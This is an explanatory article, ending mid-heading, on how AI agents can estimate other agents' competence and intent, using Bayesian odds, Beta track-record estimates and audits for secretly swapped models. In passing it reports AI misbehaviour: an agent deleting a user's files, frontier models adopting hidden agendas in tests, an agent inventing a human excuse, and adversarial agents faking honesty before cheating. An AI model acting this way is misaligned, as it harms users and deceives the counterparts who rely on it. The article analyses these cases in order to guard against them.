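# How AI Agents Should Judge the Reliability of Other Agents

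## What judging another agent's reliability involves

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions as well as to write text. It can browse websites, run code, send messages and spend money, usually for a person or organisation called its principal. As it works, it deals with counterparts, which are other agents or people whose work or statements it needs but whose inner workings it cannot inspect. Judging a counterpart's reliability means estimating how well things will turn out if the agent depends on that counterpart, and then deciding how much to check.

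Computer scientists worked on this problem well before language models. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, surveyed research on open systems, where agents with different owners and aims can join and leave freely. Rules can prevent some cheating in these systems. For example, making the bids in an auction public stops the auctioneer from tampering with them. But rules rarely cover everything, and an agent never has full information about its partners, so it has to form its own beliefs about which of them will do what they say they will.

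Consumers now hand everyday tasks to AI agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that fills in forms, negotiates and pays for its user, asking for approval before a purchase. By late September 2026, Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Sellers, in turn, have to judge these agents. Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site over security, privacy and transparency concerns, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

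Sometimes both parties to a deal are agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, traded the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars, with no human approving any of them. That market was friendly, but *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) covers a harsher setting, in which agents negotiate repeatedly with a covert adversary among them.

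An agent may also delegate part of its own job. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the work. They list four options for an agent with a task: do it alone, pass it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, use another agent that has already earned its trust, or try a new one. When two agents share a task, they must decide at every step how far to trust each other's work. Chu and Huang (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that accepting a partner's bad work spreads its errors, while checking all of the partner's work takes so much effort that sharing the task is no longer worthwhile.

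### Trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Trustworthiness, trust, reliance and verification are different things, though people blur them in everyday speech. A counterpart's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make relying on it turn out well. Trust is the judging agent's estimate of those qualities, and the estimate may be wrong. Reliance is using the counterpart's work or word without checking it. Verification is checking first, which takes time or other resources.

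Researchers use these terms in other ways, which causes some confusion. Most later work borrows its definition of trust from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who defined it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. They call the estimate "perceived trustworthiness", and their term "risk taking in relationship" corresponds to reliance. They count monitoring the other party as not taking that risk. Ramchurn and colleagues instead define trust as a belief about the other party, which is close to an estimate.

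*TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) applies the 1995 definition to language models. In its data, an assistant shows trust when it acts on a user's claim that it cannot verify, and distrust when it completes the same request without depending on the claim. So an agent can distrust without refusing. For example, a purchasing agent that doubts a supplier can still hire it and arrange the job so that little depends on whether the supplier is reliable.

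An agent can estimate another agent's reliability well and still choose the wrong precaution. Chu and Huang observe that a reliable partner's work may still deserve a check when an error would do serious harm, and that checking an unreliable partner's work achieves little if the result could not change the decision. Similarly, Mayer and colleagues note that people can cooperate without trust when a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Trust is calibrated when it matches the evidence and leads to the level of caution with the lowest expected loss.

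### Competence, intent and recklessness

Mayer and colleagues break trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Their example is an employee whom colleagues would trust with technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the trusting party, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. These qualities can vary independently. A potential mentor may know the profession thoroughly and be honest with everyone but have no attachment to the junior colleague. A kind mentor who lacks that knowledge could damage the colleague's career by talking to the wrong people.

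A slightly different division is more useful for dealings between agents. Competence is how likely a counterpart is to do a given task correctly when it tries, which is nearly the same as ability. Intent is what the counterpart is trying to bring about, including whether it would gain from harming or deceiving the other side. Requiring benevolence would be too strict, because a supplier that wants only its fee is not benevolent in the 1995 sense but may still be safe to buy from, as long as it doesn't lie to get the fee. Intent therefore includes some of benevolence and the honesty part of integrity.

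Recklessness is knowingly taking a serious risk that the expected benefit does not justify. An agent that does not know a command will erase data is therefore incompetent in that respect, not reckless. The 1995 model has no separate category for recklessness. Integrity comes closest, because someone who takes such risks with another's property breaks a principle that the owner surely holds. But a reckless agent may be skilled and truthful, and may sincerely hope that all goes well. Judging recklessness separately matters for software that acts on its own. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, treats the quality of the agent's output and its respect for the limits of its authority as properties that may diverge.

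A program's intent is the outcome its behaviour is steering towards, which its owner may have set by instruction. Using the word this way requires no assumption about what the program feels. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents have no hidden agenda against their own users, though they note that frontier models have adopted something like one in controlled tests. They expect this to change where agents work for many different people and organisations, because each agent then has objectives that the others do not know.

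### Three bidders for one job

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent has to hire another agent to merge duplicates and remove dead addresses in a customer database of 50,000 records. Three agents it doesn't know bid for the job.

- Alder is honest but weak. It gets about one merge in ten wrong, and it admits this when asked.
- Birch cleans almost perfectly, then bills for thirty hours of computing when it used twenty.
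- Cedar is able and bills correctly. It works directly on the live database without making a backup, although it knows that an interrupted run can destroy records for good.

Cedar's habit fits the definition of recklessness. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in fifty goes wrong and that losing the records would cost the retailer $20,000. The expected loss is then $400 a job, while a backup costs perhaps $10. By skipping the backup, Cedar saves the $10 and leaves the retailer with the risk. Even so, forty-nine clients in fifty would see flawless work.

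The retailer can catch Alder's mistakes by checking a sample of the finished records. At an error rate of one in ten, a sample of 200 merges would contain about twenty mistakes, enough to show that the work needs redoing or a second pass. The same check would find nothing wrong with Birch's records, but under a fixed price Birch would earn nothing by padding its hours. Neither measure works for Cedar, because its records and bill look right until the day the run breaks off, when it is too late for a check. The retailer has to give Cedar a copy of the database or make its own backup beforehand.

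A single reliability score would leave all this out. If the purchasing agent gave each bidder 0.9, it would know roughly how much to worry about each one but not which fault to expect, so it could not choose the right precaution.

Cedar has counterparts in real life. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, who works at Meta, described an agent built on the OpenClaw software deleting files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. It is unclear from her account whether the agent understood the danger, so it could just as easily have made a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues use deleting a database as an example of an irreversible act, which calls for stricter limits on authority than drafting an email does.

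### Bayes' rule in odds form

The purchasing agent sees only the three proposals, and later perhaps an invoice or a trial result, not the descriptions above. It must infer from this evidence what kind of bidder it faces, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do so.

Take a hypothesis H, say that a bidder pads its bills, and a piece of evidence E. The rule states that the probability of H given E equals P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), where P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true. Write the same line for the opposite hypothesis, divide one by the other, and P(E) cancels. What remains is the odds form:

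posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H), or how many times more likely the evidence is if the bidder pads its bills than if it doesn't.

Suppose one in ten unknown bidders pads its bills, so the prior odds that Birch does are 1 to 9. The purchasing agent asks Birch for an invoice from an earlier job and finds a charge that matches nothing in the work log. Padders leave such a charge on 60 per cent of their invoices, while honest bidders do so by mistake on 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and the posterior odds are 6 to 9. This gives a 40 per cent probability that Birch pads its bills, so Birch is still more likely to be honest. A second stray charge on a separate invoice would raise the odds to 36 to 9, or a probability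 of 80 per cent.

Multiplying twice is correct only if the two charges are independent once we know whether the bidder is honest. If a single faulty billing template produced both, the second charge adds almost no evidence. A clean first invoice would have been weak evidence against padding, with a likelihood ratio of 40/90, and would have lowered the probability of padding from 10 per cent to about 5.

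Mayer and colleagues also include something like a prior in their model, which they call propensity to trust. It is a general willingness to trust others before having any data on a particular party, and they treat it as a stable trait that differs from person to person. A well-designed agent should instead base its prior on how often bidders of this kind cheat, where it can find out. The rule also leaves out costs. A 40 per cent chance that a bidder will pad its hours is a good reason not to pay by the hour, but it hardly matters under a fixed price.

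### What is different about AI counterparts

Much of this would also apply to a human manager hiring human contractors, but software agents differ from people in some ways that change how much weight the evidence deserves.

One model can run as thousands of copies at once. A judging agent can therefore apply what it learns about one copy's skill to other copies with the same instructions and tools. But the copies also share weaknesses, which makes a second opinion from another copy less useful. If two unrelated reviewers each miss one error in ten, both will miss the same error about one time in a hundred. Two copies of one model may fail on the same records, in which case both will miss the same error close to one time in ten. Chu and Huang include this problem in some of their test scenarios, where correlated failures limit how much safety a redundant partner adds.

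Agents can also change their names easily. Ramchurn and colleagues described an agent that sells shoddy goods, leaves as soon as it has the money and comes back under a new identity, so a blank record is poor evidence that an agent hasn't cheated before.

The name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. Many agents run on models rented from a provider through an API, a connection that takes in requests and returns text. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses providers that secretly answer a fraction of requests with a cheaper model. Because no single reply is enough to reveal the swap, the company's test scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for ordinary settings that shift all replies together, and counts the replies that still look odd. With 200 requests and one reply in ten swapped, the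 test detected the main substitute with a probability between 0.33 and 1.00, depending on the model and the type of request. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release served from the developer's own platform, it never detected swaps of one reply in ten, even with 400 requests. The auditor also needs its own copy of the advertised model, so the test can't be used on models whose makers keep them private.

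*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents one such swap, in which a reseller charged the official price for GPT-5 while its responses bore the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. It is harder to tell how common these swaps are. *AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Gao and colleagues that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models because their output differed from the reference version's. But *AgentProv* also notes that a provider's own standing instructions to the model can change the text enough to cause a false accusation, so some of those services may have been honest.

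For the purchasing agent, this makes every track record weaker evidence. Twenty good jobs under Alder's name are evidence about whichever model did them. If Alder's owner has since switched models, the old results say little about Alder's present competence, though they may still show how the owner does business. Alder might not know about the switch if its supplier made it. The people an agent represents can miss such differences too. In parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic secretly gave some employees a smaller model, which got them worse prices, yet they rated their deals as fair as other employees rated theirs.

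A human contractor needs time and some knowledge of the trade to write a careful, well-organised proposal, so the proposal is some evidence of reliability. A language model can produce one in seconds, whether or not it can do the job and whether or not its owner means to cheat. The likelihood ratio of good prose is therefore close to 1, which means it barely changes the odds that the agent is reliable. A confident tone is hardly better evidence, because current models tend to be overconfident even when they have the facts wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note.

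Fluency also makes some falsehoods hard to interpret. During Project Deal, one agent excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a human on the internet. Nobody stood to gain from the story. An invented excuse is much weaker evidence of bad intent when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a human seller, because agents with nothing to hide also make up such details.

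## Estimating competence from a track record

Finished work can be much stronger evidence of a bidder's reliability than a well-written proposal, which barely changes the odds. Suppose the purchasing agent checks ten of Alder's merges and finds nine correct. Ten merges are too few to show that Alder's long-run success rate is 0.9, so the agent needs to estimate that rate and work out how far off the estimate could be.

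### The Beta estimate

Let p be the unknown chance that Alder gets a merge right. Before checking any work, the agent can treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If merges are independent, the probability of a particular run of g good and b bad outcomes is pᵍ(1 − p)ᵇ. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule makes the updated probability density of p proportional to that same expression. Scaled to a total area of 1, the curve is a Beta distribution with parameters g + 1 and b + 1. Its mean is also the probability that the next merge will be right:

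estimated success rate = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this formula for rating online traders from the feedback of many partners, but it works equally well on one agent's own observations. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad give (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. Adding the 1 and 2 is like starting the record with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which stops an agent from concluding after a single good job that the other agent never fails.

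If Alder gets nine merges right and one wrong, its estimated reliability is 10/12, or 0.83. With ninety right and ten wrong, the estimate is 91/102, or 0.89. The raw share of correct merges is 0.9 in both cases, but the longer record leaves much less uncertainty. For a mean m, the standard deviation of the curve is the square root of m(1 − m)/(g + b + 3), which is 0.10 after ten merges and 0.03 after a hundred. With 95 per cent probability, p lies between 0.59 and 0.98 after ten merges, and between 0.83 and 0.94 after a hundred. If the retailer needs at least 80 per cent of merges done right, the probability that Alder meets that standard is 68 per cent on the short record and over 99 per cent on the long one.

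An agent that knows how well similar agents usually perform shouldn't start from a uniform prior. If database cleaners usually get nine merges in ten right, it can start with nine imaginary successes and one imaginary failure. Adding Alder's short record then gives an estimate of 18/20, or 0.90. After a hundred real merges, the two priors give almost the same estimate.

### Counterparts that change

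The formula assumes that p stays fixed, which fails if Alder's owner switches to another model. Jøsang and Ismail deal with change by multiplying both g and b by a forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, before adding 1 to the count that each new outcome belongs to. At λ = 1 the agent forgets nothing, and at λ = 0 only the latest outcome counts.

Suppose Alder completes twenty good jobs, its owner then installs a cheaper model, and the next five jobs fail.

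| Forgetting factor λ | Estimate after 20 good jobs | Estimate after 5 failures | Ceiling on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The ceiling exists because g can't exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 5 when λ is 0.8. An agent that forgets this fast will notice a change quickly, but it can't tell an excellent counterpart from a fairly good one. Jøsang and Ismail therefore suggest setting λ according to how fast the counterpart is likely to change. They also let feedback on valuable deals carry more weight, so that a string of trivial deals doesn't dominate the record.

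When the agent knows when a partner was updated, it can do better than gradual forgetting by setting aside the outcomes that the update made stale. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, a software change affects a partner's performance in one domain but not another. Old results from the unchanged domain are still good evidence there, and a single forgetting factor would needlessly discount them.

### Clean records and rare disasters

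An agent with no failures is harder to judge than one with a few. Let q be the true failure rate. The chance of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ, and the usual 95 per cent upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Taking logarithms of (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

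Cedar, an agent that works on live databases without a backup, ruins one job in fifty on average. It has a 36 per cent chance of completing fifty jobs without an accident, and a client who saw it do so could only conclude that its failure rate is probably below 6 per cent. If an accident would cost $20,000, a $10 backup is worth buying whenever the risk is above 1 in 2,000. Cedar would have to complete about 6,000 jobs without an accident before the client could conclude that its failure rate is probably below that threshold.

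The best guess at the failure rate is lower than the upper limit. After fifty clean jobs, the Beta estimate is 1/52, or 1.9 per cent. Another common prior for an agent that knows nothing starts with half a success and half a failure, and it gives 1.0 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can lead to conflicting advice, and that using upper limits out of caution may backfire in decisions. Suppose a rival bidder has failed 40 times in 1,000 jobs. Its upper limit is about 5 per cent, so an agent comparing upper limits would choose it over the bidder with fifty clean jobs, even though the rival's estimated failure rate is at least twice as high. The paper recommends putting everything known into the prior and then using the whole distribution.

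The 3/n rule also requires independent trials. The risk with Cedar comes from interrupted runs, so fifty jobs done in one night on a steady connection barely test that risk.

### What spoils the evidence

All these formulas use the counts as recorded, but a success often shows less about a counterpart than it seems to, in some cases because the counterpart had help. If an employee marked the doubtful duplicates for Alder in advance, the good results are evidence about Alder and the employee together. Chu and Huang make the same point about partners who succeed under guidance and must later work alone. The purchasing agent should log assisted jobs separately.

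Joint work causes a deeper problem because its results may not show how reliable each agent is. Say Alder merges the duplicates, another agent removes the dead addresses, and the retailer learns only whether the finished file is right. If Alder succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its partner 98 per cent, about 88 per cent of the files will be right, and the same would be true if the rates were swapped. The retailer can't tell which agent is weaker, however many files it sees, unless it checks their work separately or pairs them with other partners.

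A record built on easy tasks will also overstate an agent's competence on harder ones. If Alder gets 95 per cent of simple merges right but only 60 per cent of hard ones, its success rate will be about 92 per cent when nine-tenths of the merges are simple, but about 78 per cent on a database where half are hard. An agent that can turn down work may pick the easy jobs and so inflate its record without saying anything false.

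An agent's performance on one task may be a poor predictor of its performance on another, even when the tasks look alike. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's performance varied widely between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, so skill in a subject did not explain which tasks the model did well on. The paper concludes that anyone validating a model must validate it on each particular task.

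One approach is to weight each past outcome by how similar the old task is to the new one. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) describes a memory that does this for groups of language models. The memory represents each task as a direction in a mathematical space and counts each of a peer's past answers as +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A peer's score for a new question is the sum of those marks, each multiplied by a decay factor for age and by the squared similarity between the two tasks. Good results in mathematics therefore add little to a peer's score on a question that calls for looking up facts. On kinds of task outside the training set, choosing a peer by this score alone, before seeing any answers, beat both majority voting and always using the best single peer. But the memory needs feedback on which answers were right, and its accuracy rose with the share of answers that received feedback.

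### Epistemic Context Learning

Often nobody supplies those reports, and an agent has to work out which peers have been right. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. The models received several past questions with each peer's answers, but not the correct answers. They then had to answer a new question, which they received along with the peers' answers to it.

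They first trained two small models on all of this material at once. At test time they swapped the peers' roles, so that the one with the perfect record was now wrong and the one with the worst record was right. If the models had relied on the record, their accuracy should have fallen sharply. When the models could read the peers' reasoning, it fell only slightly, in one model's case from 86.5 to 81.1 per cent on mathematics problems. The models were judging the peers by how convincing their current answers looked.

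Epistemic Context Learning prevents this by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the history and writes a profile of the peers, which in one version names the most trustworthy peer. In the second, it sees the profile instead of the history, along with the new question and the peers' answers. For small models, the method adds reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, with a separate reward for naming the right peer. Without the two stages, the same reward lowered one model's accuracy from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

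The main tests used MMLU-Pro, which has broad knowledge questions, and GPQA, which has harder science questions. Each model had five rounds of history for each of four peers, so a random guess would pick the most reliable peer 25 per cent of the time. In the hostile version, one peer was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers.

| Model | Picked the reliable peer, MMLU-Pro | Picked the reliable peer, GPQA |
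|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98–100% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 90–92.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 85–90% |
| Qwen 3-4B, after training | 97–99% | 50–52.5% |
| Qwen 3-8B, after training | 82–87% | 40–42% |

The small models probably did worse on GPQA because they could not identify which past answers were right. The GPQA test set had only 40 questions, so a score of 40 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 26 to 55 per cent, and the low end of that range is barely above chance.

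Training helped most where a model started out weak. Both Qwen models steadily improved at picking the reliable peer on GPQA during training. With only the peers' answers visible, Qwen 3-8B's accuracy on hostile GPQA rose from 35 to 50 per cent. But the same model scored 52.5 per cent when trained to answer alone, so it gained nothing from having four peers, even though one of them was always right. Qwen 3-4B did better, reaching 82 to 90 per cent on hostile MMLU-Pro, ahead of a model about eight times its size that had no history to use.

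Relying on the record can mislead an agent when a previously reliable peer makes a mistake. In the version that didn't require naming a peer, Gemini 3 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent when the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer. GPT-5-mini's score fell only from 85.6 to 81.1 per cent, which suggests it was still checking the answers against its own knowledge.

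Real track records are also much less clear-cut than these. When one peer is always right and the rest are always wrong, five rounds are plenty to identify the reliable one. If one peer were right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the weaker one would match or beat the stronger over five rounds about half the time. Remembering past dealings also doesn't guarantee better results. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (2026) studied peers that differed mainly in what evidence they could see, and found that memory changed whom the agents consulted but did not detectably improve the accuracy of their answers.

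### Stated confidence

The purchasing agent can also ask Alder how confident it is of doing this job well. The answer might add to the track record because it is about this particular job. Its value depends on calibration and discrimination. Alder's confidence is calibrated if, for instance, 80 per cent of the jobs it rates at 80 per cent succeed. It discriminates if Alder gives higher numbers to the jobs that succeed than to those that fail. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent can correct for poor calibration by lowering the numbers, but no correction will make them useful if they don't discriminate.

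Language models reliably overestimate their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on programming tasks. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. The researchers then offered each model contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, about half of which it could complete. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their losses to turn down more contracts, while several others did not. An agent that accepts a job and fails may therefore have believed it would succeed.

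Predictions about longer jobs can be nearly useless. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models write code for 100 difficult software tasks, then asked another copy of each model to judge the finished work. The copies predicted success rates of 61 to 77 per cent, against actual rates of 22 to 35 per cent, and they barely distinguished successes from failures (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Agreement between models didn't indicate accuracy either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction on 87 per cent of the tasks, and only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were correct. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, this only lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction worked better.

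Later work shows the same gap. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) found that models overestimated their success on command-line tasks by 13 to 41 points, and that small models were furthest off. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found, more encouragingly, that agents' confidence was useful for ranking, though the numbers should be corrected before anyone reads them as probabilities.

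Comparing the confidence of different counterparts is even riskier, because some models simply state higher numbers than others. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts to their authors' ages. DeepSeek V4 was right 23 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 88 per cent, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 67 per cent. An agent that hired the more confident model would have picked the less accurate one. For five of the six models, confidence was either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with being right. Lee chose the texts to defy stereotypes about age, so the result shows that confidence can fail badly but doesn't measure how often it does.

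Some models do well on more ordinary questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105, but five models did worse than the guesser.

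Models may contain better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it examined, but this was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. A purchasing agent can't look inside Alder, but Alder's developer could train it to report its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its task. Across three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of that gain came from cruder clues, since in two of the environments a formula using only the number of steps and the output length predicted success at least as well. The trained agent was also better at recognising which tasks it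 would fail than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

Since the purchasing agent seldom knows how a bidder's model was trained, it should keep a record of what each bidder claimed and what happened. Suppose Alder said it was "certain" before 90 per cent of the jobs that went well and 80 per cent of those that went badly. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or about 1.1, so hearing "certain" would raise a 50 per cent chance of success to only 53 per cent. If Alder gives numbers, the agent can apply the Beta formula to each level of confidence separately. If six of the ten jobs that Alder rated at 90 per cent went well, the estimated chance of success for the next job it rates at 90 per cent is 7/12, or 58 per cent. The correction works only while Alder keeps making claims in the same way, and a bidder has a reason to change if it learns that sounding surer wins more work.

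## Inferring intent from what a counterpart does and says

A track record shows how often a counterpart succeeds, but not what it is trying to achieve. Birch, the bidder that pads its bills, would have an excellent record of correct merges. The purchasing agent has to infer a counterpart's goal from its behaviour.

### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions. The observer assumes that the counterpart is acting sensibly towards some goal, lists the goals it might have, and asks which of them makes the observed actions most probable. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the formula:

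P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for each goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule with goals as the hypotheses. To judge Birch's stray charges, the purchasing agent needed figures on how often padders leave them. An inverse planner can instead get its likelihoods by calculating what an agent with a given goal would probably do, so it can interpret behaviour it has never seen before.

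In one experiment, sixteen people watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through simple mazes towards one of three marked places. They rated how likely each place was to be its goal. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a short cut to one place, B. When the dot went around the wall anyway, people thought B was a less likely goal than when the dot took the same path past a solid wall. So what an action reveals about an agent's goal depends partly on the alternatives the agent passed up. For example, a supplier that turns down a fair price reveals little about its goals if other buyers are waiting, but more if it has no other buyers and its stock is about to spoil.

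Psychologists call the ability to work out what others think and want "theory of mind", so these models are called Bayesian theory of mind. The 2009 model assumed that the agent knew its surroundings fully. *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind* describes later models that infer beliefs as well as desires. This helps when a supplier refuses a fair price only because it is wrong about the market price.

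Computer scientists developed similar methods for games, called opponent modelling. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) traces the idea back to a 1951 method in which each player predicts the other's moves from how often it made them before. Type-based reasoning needs fewer observations. It starts from a list of types, each a full description of how one kind of counterpart behaves. After each action, the observer uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type. A few actions can be enough if the true type, or one close to it, is on the list.

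### Five rejected offers

Suppose the purchasing agent is negotiating with another firm's agent over a shared delivery contract. Nine in ten such agents are honest hard bargainers, which reject a fair offer half the time in the hope of a better one. The rest are saboteurs, which want the talks to fail and reject fair offers 80 per cent of the time. The purchasing agent makes five fair offers, and the other agent rejects all five.

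Each rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and five of them multiply to about 10.5. The prior odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 10.5 to 9, and the probability of a saboteur rises with each rejection from 10 per cent to 15, 22, 31, 42 and then about 54 per cent. An acceptance would have a ratio of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, so one acceptance almost exactly cancels two rejections.

This result depends on which types of agent the observer considers. Suppose another one in ten of these agents is honest but has a price limit from its manager that makes it reject 95 per cent of such offers, leaving 80 per cent as ordinary hard bargainers. After the same five rejections, the probability that the agent is a saboteur is only 24 per cent, and the probability that it has a price limit is 57 per cent. An observer that had not considered price limits would have mistaken an honest agent for a saboteur.

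If there are again two types, and the saboteur rejects fair offers only half the time, as an honest bargainer does, each rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability that the counterpart is a saboteur therefore stays at 10 per cent, however many fair offers it rejects.

### Counterparts that copy honest behaviour

An agent can choose its actions for the conclusions an observer will draw from them, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) calls "inverse inverse planning". A saboteur that expects others to study its behaviour has good reason to do this, and a covert adversary in a repeated negotiation might too. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* models the tactic with two agents that can reason about each other. One agent distorts its signals, like house buyers who feign disinterest to get a better deal, and the other learns to discount them.

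A dishonest agent that imitates an honest one must give up whatever it could gain by cheating now. It will do so if it expects to gain enough later. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a player may build a reputation early in a long game even if the others are only slightly unsure of that player's payoffs. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who doesn't know the other side's motives and can learn about them only from its actions. A dishonest partner then gains by being accurate and useful until it can gain more by exploiting the listener's trust.

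Suppose that 90 per cent of suppliers are honest, 5 per cent are impatient cheats that cheat on three small jobs in ten, and 5 per cent are patient cheats that wait for a big job. After ten clean small jobs, the chance that a supplier is an impatient cheat has fallen from 5 per cent to 0.15 per cent, but the chance that it is a patient cheat has risen slightly, to 5.3 per cent. The clean record is therefore no evidence against the cheats that could do the most damage.

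In general, a kept promise is evidence of honesty only to the extent that the observer expected a dishonest counterpart to break it. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) use this to limit how often an observer can wrongly expect a broken promise. Suppose the observer is initially 50 per cent sure that a counterpart always keeps its word. Each time the observer sees at least a 20 per cent risk of a broken promise and the counterpart keeps its word, the probability of honesty rises by a factor of at least 1.25 (1/0.8). This can happen at most three times, because a fourth would take the probability past 100 per cent. After that, the observer always sees less than a 20 per cent risk, so each further kept promise is weak evidence.

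### Signals that are hard to fake

Behaviour remains informative when a dishonest counterpart would lose more than it gained by copying it. Suppose Birch could earn $200 by padding its hours. The purchasing agent asks every bidder for a $500 deposit, which the bidder loses if an audit finds a false charge, and audits catch half of all false charges. Padding would now cost Birch $250 on average, more than it would earn. An honest bidder that makes a billing mistake on one invoice in ten expects to lose only $25. So a bidder that willingly puts down the deposit is probably not planning to pad this bill.

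The deposit works because it costs the cheat more than the honest bidder. Raising a flat entry fee instead would drive out the honest rival first, because Birch expects to make more from the contract. The deposit must also be in proportion to what a bidder could steal, because one that hopes to steal $20,000 will risk $500.

A counterpart's conduct when honesty costs it money is informative for a similar reason. If the retailer overpays by $5, almost any counterpart, honest or not, will return the money. Suppose the overpayment is $5,000, and 90 per cent of honest counterparts would return it but only 20 per cent of dishonest ones would. A return then multiplies the odds that the counterpart is honest by 4.5. But a cheat waiting for a $20,000 opportunity may also return the $5,000, so good conduct supports trust only up to roughly the stakes at which the agent has seen it. Overpaying on purpose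 to test a counterpart is also useless if the counterpart suspects a test.

The purchasing agent can also check whether a counterpart's actions fit its stated reasons. If the other firm's agent blames its five refusals on the delivery date, the purchasing agent can move the date and leave the price alone. Suppose an honest bargainer would then refuse 20 per cent of the time, while a saboteur would find a new objection 80 per cent of the time. A sixth refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the probability of a saboteur from 54 to 82 per cent. An acceptance would lower it to 23 per cent. Albrecht and Stone describe negotiation programs that could support this check by estimating from a counterpart's bids how much weight it puts on each issue. A mismatch isn't proof of sabotage, because honest bargainers also hide their priorities.

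### Cheap talk

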